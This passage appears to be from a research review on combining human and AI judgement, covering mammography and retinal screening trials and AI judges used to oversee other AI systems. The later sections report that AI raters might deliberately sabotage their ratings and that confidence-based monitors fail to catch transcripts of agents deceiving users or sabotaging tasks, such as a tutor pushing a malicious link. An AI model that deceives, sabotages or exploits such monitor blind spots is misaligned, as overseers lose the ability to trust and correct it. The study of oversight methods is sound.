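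The experts usually noticed the errors that the team had planted. Given one planted error and one sound score, they would agree less with the planted error about 77% of the time. The planted errors may have been easier to spot than natural ones, since the team kept only those that an expert could verify from the video. On the scores that the team had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's advice. This gain is probably overstated, because the person who set the reference scores had also consulted the AI's comments. The comparison also excludes the planted errors, where over-reliance would have done the most damage.

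Advice-first designs are quicker and can direct attention to something the person would have overlooked. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes a study in which AI support improved radiologists' accuracy and drew more of their attention to suspicious areas. But AI can also draw attention away from other areas. In the Nottingham experiment, which used eye-tracking cameras, readers looked slightly less intensively at cancers the AI had missed, with 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 unaided.

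Evidence-only designs might avoid some of this because they give the reader no answer to copy. In the nearest comparison, by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists improved when they received the clinical history but not when they received the AI's probabilities. However, the history added new information, while the AI's probabilities were based on the same X-ray the radiologists were reading. An AI that selected passages from the record could still mislead readers by leaving something out, just as an unmarked area on a mammogram can suggest that nothing is there.

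None of these experiments assigned people at random to all three designs, so they cannot show which is best. Agarwal and colleagues come closest to testing whether order matters. Some of their radiologists always read without the AI first, and others went through the conditions in random order. They found no evidence that order affected diagnostic quality. If that holds elsewhere, asking for an initial answer would make over-reliance easier to measure but would not by itself teach people how much weight to give the AI.

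## Combined workflows tested in screening programmes

Most experiments on AI advice use past cases with known outcomes. In a working screening programme, a combined workflow also determines which women have further tests, and therefore which cancers are found. Unlike reader experiments, trials in these programmes can show whether fewer cancers appear between screening rounds, but they leave gaps in the four-way table of outcomes.

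### What a fair test needs

Researchers should compare a combined workflow with current practice and with the better single reader. A study that compared the human in the invented example only with and without the AI's answers would show an improvement, but not that the AI did better by itself. Current practice in European breast screening already combines readers, usually two radiologists and a panel that settles their disagreements. An AI workflow can outperform that combination and still do worse than the AI followed by the same panel.

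The team should fix the whole rule before the test, including the AI's cut-off, who reads which cases and who settles disputes. It should choose that rule using patients who are not in the test. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer chose the AI's cut-off on 10,000 cases from each of two NHS centres, and the study team removed all of those women's examinations before drawing the 50,000 test cases. A cut-off can still miss its target in a new setting. Baek and colleagues tested an AI on retinal photographs with a cut-off meant to detect 99% of disease, but it detected only about 93% of macular degeneration and of diabetic retinopathy.

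As in any paired study, the team should report missed disease and false alarms separately and check a random sample of the cases on which the readers agree. Instead of checking a sample, screening studies follow all the women through a cancer registry, ideally until the next screening round.

The team also needs to repeat the test after each AI update, because a new version can miss different cancers, as Larsen and colleagues found with Transpara. If a programme has a second person read only the top-scoring mammograms, an update will change which cancers that person sees. Tests on stored mammograms can show that change, but not how radiologists will respond to the new version's marks.

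### How many cases a test needs

Suppose that, in every 1,000 cases, a workflow corrects 30 of the AI's errors and spoils 10 of its right answers. Its accuracy is then 2 percentage points higher than the AI's. If the team records both answers for every case, the number of cases it needs is approximately

n = [1.96 × √(c + s) + 0.84 × √(c + s − (c − s)²)]² ÷ (c − s)²

where c is the share of cases the workflow corrects and s is the share it spoils. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the assumed rates are right. With c = 0.03 and s = 0.01,

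n = [0.392 + 0.167]² ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 780

In 780 cases, the team should expect the workflow to correct about 23 errors and introduce about 8. A workflow that corrects 20 errors and introduces 10 per 1,000 cases has half the net gain and needs about three times as many cases, or 2,350. More disagreement also increases the number of cases needed. A workflow that corrects 60 errors and introduces 40 per 1,000 cases has the same net gain as the first but needs about 1,960.

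Comparing the AI's and the workflow's answers on the same patients requires far fewer cases than testing them on separate groups. With separate groups, the team would need about 4,700 patients in each to detect a rise from 85% to 87%.

To show the same improvement in sensitivity, the team needs 780 patients who have the disease. If five in every 1,000 women have a cancer that screening can find, this means screening about 156,000 women.

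Few trials are that large, so many set out to show only that a workflow is "non-inferior", meaning not much worse than current practice. For the ScreenTrustCAD trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) set the margin at 15% fewer cancers detected. They chose it because the least sensitive quarter of radiologists in an earlier study had been 15% less sensitive than the most sensitive quarter. They calculated that 55,000 women would give 87% power. A programme that finds 250 cancers could find up to 37 fewer and stay within this margin, so the actual results matter more than the label "non-inferior".

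### ScreenTrustCAD: three independent readers

The trial added an AI, Lunit INSIGHT, to the two radiologists who read each mammogram at a Stockholm hospital. All three examined the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's answers. If any of them flagged a mammogram, two radiologists met to decide whether to recall the woman, and they could then see the AI's scores and marks. Because the team recorded all three answers, it could work out which women's mammograms would have gone to a meeting under four workflows.

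| | Two radiologists | AI and one radiologist | AI alone | AI and two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial human readings per woman | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Women sent to the meeting | 4,104 | 4,972 | 3,162 | 6,002 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 1,379 | 1,295 | 615 | 1,447 |
| Cancers found | 250 | 261 | 246 | 269 |

Together, the AI and one radiologist found 11 more cancers than two radiologists did, with 84 fewer false recalls and half as many initial readings by radiologists. The difference of 11 comes from 19 cancers that only the AI flagged and 8 that only the second radiologist flagged. For that split, the mid-p version of McNemar's test gives P = 0.036. Dembrower and colleagues report P = 0.017, which is what a one-sided test would give.

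The case for complementarity is weaker. Compared with the AI alone, the AI and one radiologist found 15 more cancers but recalled 680 more women without cancer, or about 45 for each extra cancer. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but the trial did not test whether the AI alone, with a lower cut-off, could have found the 15 cancers with fewer false recalls.

"AI alone" is also a misleading name for a workflow that includes a meeting of two radiologists. The radiologists at the meeting dismissed 2,301 of the AI's 2,916 flags on women with no detected cancer. At least one of the initial radiologists had also flagged 227 of the 246 cancers in that column. Without those initial readings, the radiologists at the meeting would have had only the AI's flag, and they might have dismissed some of those cancers.

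### What the panel did with each reader's flags

A follow-up study of 54,991 women, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), counts the panel's decisions by who had flagged each mammogram.

| Flagged by | Mammograms | Recalled | Cancers | Cancers per recall | Cancers per flagged mammogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0% |
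| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 9.7% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 28.3% |

The last column is the share of flagged women who were recalled, multiplied by the share of recalled women who had cancer. This is 4.6% × 22%, or 1.0%, for the AI alone and 14.2% × 3.4%, or 0.5%, for one radiologist alone. The panel was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged only by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI, although the AI's flags were twice as likely to lead to a detected cancer. A flag from one radiologist alone was hardly informative, since the trial found cancer in 0.4% of all the women.

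The 22% is an average for the 86 women the panel found most suspicious among those whom only the AI had flagged. The next woman it might have recalled could have had a much lower chance of cancer, so the average is not enough to conclude that the panel should have recalled more women. The other 1,800 had no further tests. The panel may have missed no cancers among them, but if 1% had cancer, it missed 18, almost as many as the 19 it found. The figures of 1.0% and 0.5% are therefore minimum yields, and nobody can yet calculate whether the panel did better than the break-even for arbitration.

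The panel may have given the AI too little weight. Dembrower and colleagues suggest that its members were inclined to dismiss the AI's flags because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes another possible explanation from the follow-up, that the signs were less obvious to a radiologist. If the panel distrusted the AI too much, a programme could hide which reader raised the flag or show the panel each reader's past results. If radiologists cannot see what the AI has marked, a different kind of scan might help more than discussing the same image again.

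The table is a clearer guide for mammograms that the AI cleared. The panel recalled 623 women whom one or both radiologists had flagged and the AI had not, and 18 of them had cancer. The other 605 were more than half of all false recalls in the follow-up. A panel that gave more weight to the AI's negative results could have avoided many of these, but it would probably have missed some of the 18 cancers.

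Dembrower and colleagues planned to follow the women for 23 months to see which dismissed flags preceded a cancer. Even when a cancer follows a flag, the AI may not have marked the right place. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), a British study, an AI flagged 25% of mammograms that preceded an interval cancer but marked the precise lesion in only 58% of those, so it located about one in seven of the future interval cancers.

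### MASAI: a randomised trial

ScreenTrustCAD cannot be used to compare interval cancers between workflows, because every woman had the benefit of all three readers. The MASAI trial, also in Sweden, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the workflow and the cancers it found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the interval cancers.

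One radiologist read each mammogram that Transpara scored from 1 to 9, and two read each of the roughly 7% that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start but displayed the AI's marks only after reading the image. They were told to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

MASAI uses the AI mainly to decide how much attention radiologists give each mammogram, and a disagreement does not automatically go to a panel. The designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, making them slower to recall low-risk women and more alert with high-risk ones. In other settings, this influence might be considered a source of over-reliance.

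| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false recalls and 44% fewer readings. Because the women were assigned at random, the workflow most likely caused the extra detection.

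The evidence on interval cancers is less decisive. The published rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out a 20% increase, the trial's non-inferiority margin, but does not establish a reduction. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared within two years. Later screening would have found some of them, and others might never have caused harm.

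This also affects sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found. The AI group had about 420 known cancers and the other group about 355, although random assignment should have given them similar numbers of tumours. Detecting more cancers, even harmless ones, raises sensitivity calculated this way. The types of cancer are more reassuring. Screening found 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group than in the other group, but no more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be overdiagnosed. Among the AI group's interval cancers, 43 were of types usually more aggressive than luminal A, compared with 59 in the other group.

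MASAI also provides a check on the error profiles from smaller studies. Lehnen and colleagues had worried that the same version of Transpara might miss triple-negative cancers, but the MASAI workflow found 16, compared with 6 for double reading. It found fewer lobular cancers (31 compared with 40), although the AI had seemed better than radiologists at detecting them. Both differences are imprecise estimates, and a second reader in the standard group may have caught some lobular cancers that a single radiologist with AI would have missed.

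The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show complementarity. The radiologists clearly contributed, because recalling every woman with the top score would have meant 3,800 recalls instead of 1,110. They recalled only 39% of the women in the top 1%, despite their instructions. But the trial did not record what they would have decided without the AI, so it cannot separate the effects of the score, the marks and the extra reading of high-risk mammograms.

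### PRAIM: an observational study

PRAIM covered 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites, more than either Swedish trial, but radiologists chose when to use the AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed 461,818 of the women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI came from Vara, which employs some of the team.

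Vara's software tagged 57% of mammograms as normal in the radiologists' worklist. It also had an answer-first "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The safety net appeared only if a radiologist first read one of these mammograms as normal. It then showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

The alert appeared on 2,233 mammograms. Radiologists changed their assessment of 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Of these recalls, 38% found cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalls in the AI group. About a quarter of the alerts led to a recall, far more than the 4.6% of AI-only flags in Stockholm. One likely reason is that the German alert had a stricter cut-off than the Stockholm AI, which flagged 5.7% of mammograms. Another is that both Stockholm radiologists had already cleared the women whom only the AI flagged, whereas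 a German alert required only one radiologist to have cleared the mammogram.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. This claim may be too strong, because the other radiologist could have flagged some of them independently. It is also unresolved whether the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct, as with the flags dismissed in Stockholm.

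The comparison between groups depends heavily on statistical correction because radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose their software. Some read the tagged mammograms with the AI, then switched to another viewer for the rest, partly because the other viewer had better tools for suspicious cases. The team had not foreseen this and had to replace its original analysis.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
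|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction accounts for which radiologists read each mammogram and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. It raises the gain in detection from about 8% to 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and turns a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. When the team applied the same method to a placebo intervention, they found almost no effect, which suggests the correction worked. Still, the result changes so much with the analysis that it is weaker evidence than MASAI's. It also averages over several versions of the AI, because Vara updated its models three times during the study.

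Eisemann and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms tagged as normal. Compared with the control group, readings would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher. Radiologists in the AI group had found only 20 of their 1,679 cancers among the tagged mammograms.

A trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea prospectively. It ran standard double reading in parallel with a workflow in which the AI cleared low-risk examinations and two radiologists read the rest with its help. Among 31,301 women, the AI workflow found 15.2% more cancers with 63.6% less work, but it also recalled 14.8% more women and did not meet the non-inferiority criterion for recalls. Recalls rose with ordinary mammograms but not with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography.

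### The same accuracy with fewer readings

PRAIM, like MASAI, reports no result for the AI alone, so both show an improvement on current practice but not complementarity in the strict sense. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review, pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study in which radiologists read alone with or without AI support. Detection was 13% higher with AI, with an interval from 17% lower to 55% higher, but the review advises against using the figure because the three studies addressed different questions.

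Other workflows aim to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping accuracy the same. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes one by Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands. The AI estimates the probability of cancer and, separately, how uncertain that estimate is. If the uncertainty is low enough, the AI alone decides whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual. Measuring uncertainty separately is useful because such AI models tend to be overconfident, so an extreme probability is not always reliable.

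The team used 41,469 past examinations from 15,522 women, choosing the thresholds on half of the women and testing the workflow on the other half. The AI decided 38% of cases. The workflow recalled 23.6 women and found 6.6 cancers per 1,000, compared with 23.9 and 6.7 for double reading. It therefore matched the accuracy of double reading with 38% less work, at least on stored images. A woman whom only the AI would have recalled had no tests at the time, so the team could credit the AI with finding her cancer only if it was diagnosed later.

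The workflow may not have raised accuracy because the AI's uncertainty measure seems to identify mammograms that are hard for both the AI and radiologists, not only those on which radiologists do better. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports Verboom as saying that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain. The AI would have confidently cleared only one of the cancers found at screening, which one of the two original radiologists had also cleared.

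One obstacle to using this workflow is that 19% of recalls would be based on the AI's output alone. Radiologists could check these recalls with little extra work, because they amount to about 4.5 in every 1,000 mammograms.

Baek and colleagues' study of retinal photographs tests a workflow in which the AI and one specialist read every image and a second specialist settles disagreements. Conventional double reading needed 2.00 to 2.10 human readings per image, and the AI version needed 1.02 to 1.11. The team simulated arbitration with an answer the second specialist had already given, so the result is a majority vote of three independent readers. A live arbiter would know that the first two readers disagreed and might see the AI's answer.

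| | AI alone | AI with two specialists | Three specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macular degeneration: sensitivity | 92.9% | 84.2–95.0% | 84.5% |
| Macular degeneration: specificity | 93.8% | 97.8–99.7% | 100% |
| Diabetic retinopathy: sensitivity | 93.1% | 95.9–96.8% | 97.4% |
| Diabetic retinopathy: specificity | 98.9% | 99.9–100% | 99.9% |
| Retinal vein occlusion: sensitivity | 99.4% | 98.5–99.4% | 98.2% |
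| Retinal vein occlusion: specificity | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |

The ranges cover the three possible pairs of specialists. For diabetic retinopathy and vein occlusion, the AI workflow did not differ significantly from three specialists, so its benefit was saving about half the human readings. The specialists' own answers helped set the reference standard, which probably favoured the all-human workflow.

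For macular degeneration, the result depended on which specialists arbitrated. With the two who flagged the fewest images, arbitration removed about 340 of the AI's 358 false alarms, but the workflow missed 83 more diseased images than the AI alone. Those specialists overturned many of the AI's correct positives, so the workflow largely replaced the AI's low threshold for flagging disease with their higher one.

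Diabetic retinopathy screening is the clearest example of people correcting an AI's errors without losses that offset the gains. Depending on the pair of specialists, arbitration corrected 17 to 20 of the AI's 37 missed cases and 65 to 70 of its 72 false alarms, so the combination had both fewer missed cases and fewer false alarms than the AI alone. To establish complementarity, the combination would also have to beat the best individual specialist, judged against a reference standard that the specialists had not helped to set.

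## Combining human and AI judgements to oversee AI systems

Developers increasingly use language models to check other language models. Gorbett and colleagues describe how these AI judges grade benchmarks, filter training data, supply reward signals for training new models and monitor models in use. They are quick and cheap, but a judge may miss the same errors as the model it checks. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of a GPT-based judge that scores clinical text written by another GPT model. If both have the same gap in their knowledge, the judge will overlook the resulting errors and score the text too highly.

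Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The nine votes carried about as much information as two independent votes, because the models made the same mistakes on the same items. The panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what independent voting would have achieved, and the best single judge did at least as well as the panel.

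Combining AI judges from different providers may not make them less correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more overlap between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of AI judge also make correlated errors, so passing cases from one kind to the other gains little.

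People may be more useful partners for a model than another model is, because on the oversight tasks that Shi and colleagues collected, a model's errors were less correlated with people's than with another model's. Another reason to involve people is that more capable AI raters might deliberately sabotage their ratings, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity*. A good record would then not guarantee that a rater can be trusted. But human ratings are slow and expensive, and lay raters are often less accurate than the AI, so an overseer needs to know which cases are worth a person's time.

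### Three linked studies

Three studies have compared people and models as judges of the same material. Rishub Jain worked on all three, and each recruited lay raters through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, so the studies are not independent replications.

Jain and colleagues had raters fact-check single sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The reference standard was the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, quote evidence and reach a verdict.

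In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the approach worked on other material: exam questions, long stories, searchable facts, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving a user or sabotaging its task. They excluded one set of factual questions from the routing tests because the model got 98.3% of them right, then reserved 40% of the remaining items for setting thresholds. Shi and colleagues chose tasks closer to everyday oversight, such as deciding whether a household robot should refuse an instruction.

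| | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,918 | 1,886 | 3,957 |
| Human raters | 475 in the first experiment | 420 in the unassisted group | 416 |
| AI rater | Gemini 1.5 Pro, specially trained | GPT-5-mini | Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash |
| Human accuracy (group vote) | 80.6% | 49.9% | 62.5% |
| AI accuracy | 87.7% | 68.9% | 65.3% (Sonnet) |
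| Routed combination, and AI alone on the same items | 89.3%, 87.7% | 69.3%, 68.9% | 68.0%, 67.0% (Sonnet) |

The last two studies had almost the same oracle ceiling but different room for improvement over the AI alone. In Xu and colleagues' study, only the humans were right on 8.9% of items and only the AI on roughly 28%, and a perfect router would have reached about 78% accuracy. In Shi and colleagues' study, only the humans were right on 12.7% of items. In both studies, the actual routers beat the AI by about one percentage point or less.

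### When low confidence points to a human advantage

Jain and colleagues ran their AI rater 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict and used the share of valid runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence. They gave people the 280 sentences on which confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these and the human majority on 71.3%, a difference of about 30 sentences. That difference accounts for the entire 1.6 percentage point gain in accuracy over using the AI alone. The AI was right on about 92% of the remaining sentences.

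The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the team chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they tested it. However, a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone. Each additional correct verdict took roughly two hours of human rating time, given an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence and about 25 ratings per hour.

Xu and colleagues' best routers corrected a net four items out of 952. One reason the gain was small is that the model's confidence was low mostly on items that were hard for everyone. On the 122 test items where GPT-5-mini was least confident relative to other items in the same dataset, the model was right on 37.7% and the human majority on 35.2%. Sending such items to people can't improve accuracy much, and the routers in this study kept the AI's answer for 93% to 99% of all items.

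The study was also too small to detect such a small gain reliably. The team had planned its sample size around the effect Jain and colleagues found, but the effect was only about a quarter as large. They estimate that the study had 5.4% power to detect it, barely above the 5% of tests that would be significant by chance if routing had no effect. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect.

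Shi and colleagues tried 260 routing set-ups, each a combination of a dataset, a measure of confidence, a way of rescaling it and a human-AI pairing. Even with the best-performing routing rule chosen for each set-up, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. The one-point gain in the table is relative to an easier baseline, Sonnet alone across all 3,163 test items. Routing therefore helps an overseer who would otherwise always use Sonnet, because it gives people the kinds of task at which they are better, but on average it does not help an overseer who already knows which source is better for each kind of task.

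Routing worked best on factual questions. In Xu and colleagues' study, it raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy on the FACTS Search benchmark, whose questions have answers that people can look up, from 86.7% to 88.3%, a net gain of three questions out of 180. In Shi and colleagues' study, the best rule raised Sonnet's accuracy on the same benchmark from 81.2% to 86.2%. But Gemini 3 Flash answered 89.2% of the questions correctly without help, and routing hardly improved its accuracy.

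### Showing evidence without a verdict

An AI might still help people judge the cases that are hard for it. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help, using a separate group of raters for each. All raters judged sentences on which the AI had low confidence. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters on the 280 sentences the router would send to people.

| What the raters saw | AI right (about 169 sentences) | AI wrong (about 111) | All 280 |
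|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

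A likely explanation is that the AI's search results were more reliable than its conclusions, which were wrong about 40% of the time on these sentences. The quotations came word for word from web pages, so they could help a rater even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. Evidence also made raters spend longer on each sentence. They took the longest when shown search results without selected quotations, and their accuracy did not improve, so the AI's choice of passages seems to have mattered.

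Evidence-only help looks promising, but the support for it is weak. Its advantage over no help had a P-value of 0.023, which would not be significant after correcting for nine comparisons. The team then repeated the evidence condition with more ratings per sentence, and the routed combination reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% with unassisted raters. But many of the new raters may have had more practice, because the experiment was open to people who had taken part before. In a later round with experienced raters, the combination scored 90.3% without help and 90.5% with evidence, so practice may explain much of the earlier rise.

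The harm from showing verdicts is better established. In the later round, raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, did worse than unassisted raters on the low-confidence sentences (70.0% against 74.1%). Neither warnings that the AI could be wrong nor a bonus for accuracy prevented over-reliance. Raters shown two AI outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts did not over-rely on the AI, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters.

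Offering more than one answer does not seem to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, on the items where the model was least confident. Raters' individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. Most of that gain came from items the model got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On items the model got wrong, the rise of 5.3 points was not significant, and raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time.

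Shi and colleagues gave raters three answers from Sonnet in random order, without saying which was the model's top answer. When the top answer was wrong, raters still rarely found a correct alternative. Among those who chose a listed answer, only 11% picked the correct one on questions about deception and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred.

Their second method split each task into smaller questions. Gemini answered those it was confident about and left the rest for the rater. In practice it left few, filling in 96% of the answers on questions about different cultures, so raters mostly reviewed the model's work. In one comparison of two chatbot replies, three unassisted raters all chose the reply that the original user preferred. Three other raters, who saw a series of questions that Gemini had already answered in favour of the other reply, all chose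 that one.

| | Unassisted | With help |
|---|---|---|
| **Three candidate answers (Sonnet)** | | |
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Human accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| **Smaller questions (Gemini)** | | |
| Human accuracy, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Average accuracy hardly changed, but the raters became much less useful as a check on the model. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items, and the share of all items on which only the humans were right fell from 12.7% to about 7.1%. This lowered the oracle ceiling, the accuracy possible by always choosing the correct answer when either the humans or Sonnet gave it, from 78.0% to about 72.4%. On the robot tasks, with either kind of help, raters judged fewer of the detailed unsafe plans correctly and more of the safe ones.

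Shi and colleagues did not assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. The assistant's help was also poor on some tasks. On FACTS Search, accuracy fell by 26.3 points when raters saw three candidate answers, probably because the assistant could not search the web and the raters accepted what it produced from memory. By contrast, Jain and colleagues' evidence-only raters saw search results without the AI's answer.

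### What people and models miss

Xu and colleagues, and later Shi and colleagues, read through the disagreements to find out which kinds of cases each side got right. The counts in the table compare humans with Sonnet.

| Material | Humans more often right | Model more often right |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Xu and colleagues) | A single fact that a search can find | Several facts linked in a chain |
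| Tutoring chats with a hidden aim (Xu and colleagues) | Social manipulation, such as coaxing out an email address | Technical threats, such as suspicious links |
| AI agents doing office tasks (Xu and colleagues) | Signs of everyday fraud | Departures from instructions during routine work |
| Trading agents' reports to a manager (Shi and colleagues) | Honest reports (31 to 2) | Deceptive reports (4 to 0) |
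| Choosing the reply a user preferred (Shi and colleagues) | Nearly identical replies (42 to 25) | Other pairs (75 to 28) |
| Cultural knowledge (Shi and colleagues) | Model marked several answers true (96 to 23) | Model marked one answer true (133 to 20) |

The contrast between social manipulation and technical threats is the most appealing of these for a workflow designer. Xu and colleagues describe human and AI errors in the tutoring chats as almost completely separate, and suggest that people screen for manipulation while the AI checks for technical threats. But the test set had only 60 of these chats, and people and the AI each misjudged about ten, so the pattern should be confirmed on new cases.

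Some of the other profiles may have simpler explanations. Disagreements on the trading reports, like those on the robot tasks, seem to come from a difference in threshold, but here Sonnet was stricter and called more reports deceptive than people did, among both the deceptive reports and the honest ones. Clearer instructions about what counts as deceptive might remove many of these disagreements without a human rater. The cultural questions may not need a human rater either. Of the 1,227 questions, 1,141 had exactly one true answer, so a model that marked several was usually wrong, and a developer could ask it to reconsider.

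Shi and colleagues tested whether the earlier profiles could guide routing on new material. They turned Xu and colleagues' findings into rules for GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and decided whether a person or the AI should answer it. On average, this router scored about 1 point below the AI alone and 15 points below the ceiling. On questions about deceptive messages, it scored higher than the AI alone but lower than people alone. On the cultural questions, it lowered the score by about 7 points.

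The rules were also hard to apply consistently. They assigned careful step-by-step work to people and formal reasoning to the AI, but many logic puzzles fit both descriptions. When the team added eight worked examples to the instructions, the router changed its choice on 20 of 54 puzzles.

### Confident errors about deception

Routing by confidence is least useful for detecting deception and sabotage, where overseers may need it most. Xu and colleagues measured how well GPT-5-mini's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 306 transcripts that tested for deception or sabotage, every measure of confidence had an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than chance. Rescaling the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain no information about which answers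 are wrong.

On a mixed set of 191 items from all the routing datasets, the best measure reached 0.81. Some of that score probably came from telling hard datasets from easy ones, a problem Shi and colleagues point out in such pooled figures. That ability would not help a router that works within one dataset.

The same weakness appeared in Shi and colleagues' routing tests. Three of their routers, one based on the consistency of the answers and two on the content of the questions, all missed the same 59% (approximately) of available human corrections on the robot, deception and sabotage tasks. On the other five datasets, the share that all three missed was 3% to 4%. One cause was that models often gave the same wrong answer every time. On unsafe robot tasks, Sonnet was wrong in all five runs on 39 items that all three human raters got right. Sonnet and the raters both had full confidence on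 these items, and the router's rule gave ties to the AI.

Splitting a task into smaller questions created another way to miss deception. In Xu and colleagues' version, GPT-5-mini split the task, people answered the parts where its confidence was low, and the model assembled the final answer. This method helped with long stories and factual questions but gave the wrong answer on all 17 deception and sabotage items in the test. In one gardening chat, a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link. The model produced ten questions about subjects such as weeds and cats, but none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

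Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels, which no confidence score could predict. For the office tasks, Xu and colleagues labelled a transcript deceptive if the agent had completed a hidden harmful task, and non-deceptive if it had completed only its main task. By this rule, a transcript in which the agent tried to do harm and failed is labelled non-deceptive, and a judge who notices the attempt is marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found a transcript from the same source in which raters had noticed harmful behaviour that the label did not record.

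### How much of the opportunity is real

Shi and colleagues found room for improvement partly because they chose hard tasks. They used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several safety benchmarks on which it scored around 95% or higher.

Lucky guesses probably explain some of the disagreement too. People were right 46.1% of the time when choosing between two chatbot replies and 46.9% of the time on yes/no questions about deceptive messages. A coin toss would have scored about 50% on both. Yet these two datasets supply about a third of the test items that humans got right and Sonnet got wrong. The office transcripts in Xu and colleagues' study have a similar problem. People were right on 42.2% and the AI on 57.8%, but calling every transcript suspicious would have scored about 67%, because 71 of the 106 in the full set were labelled deceptive. The frequent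 disagreements between people and AI on this material are therefore weak evidence that their strengths are complementary.

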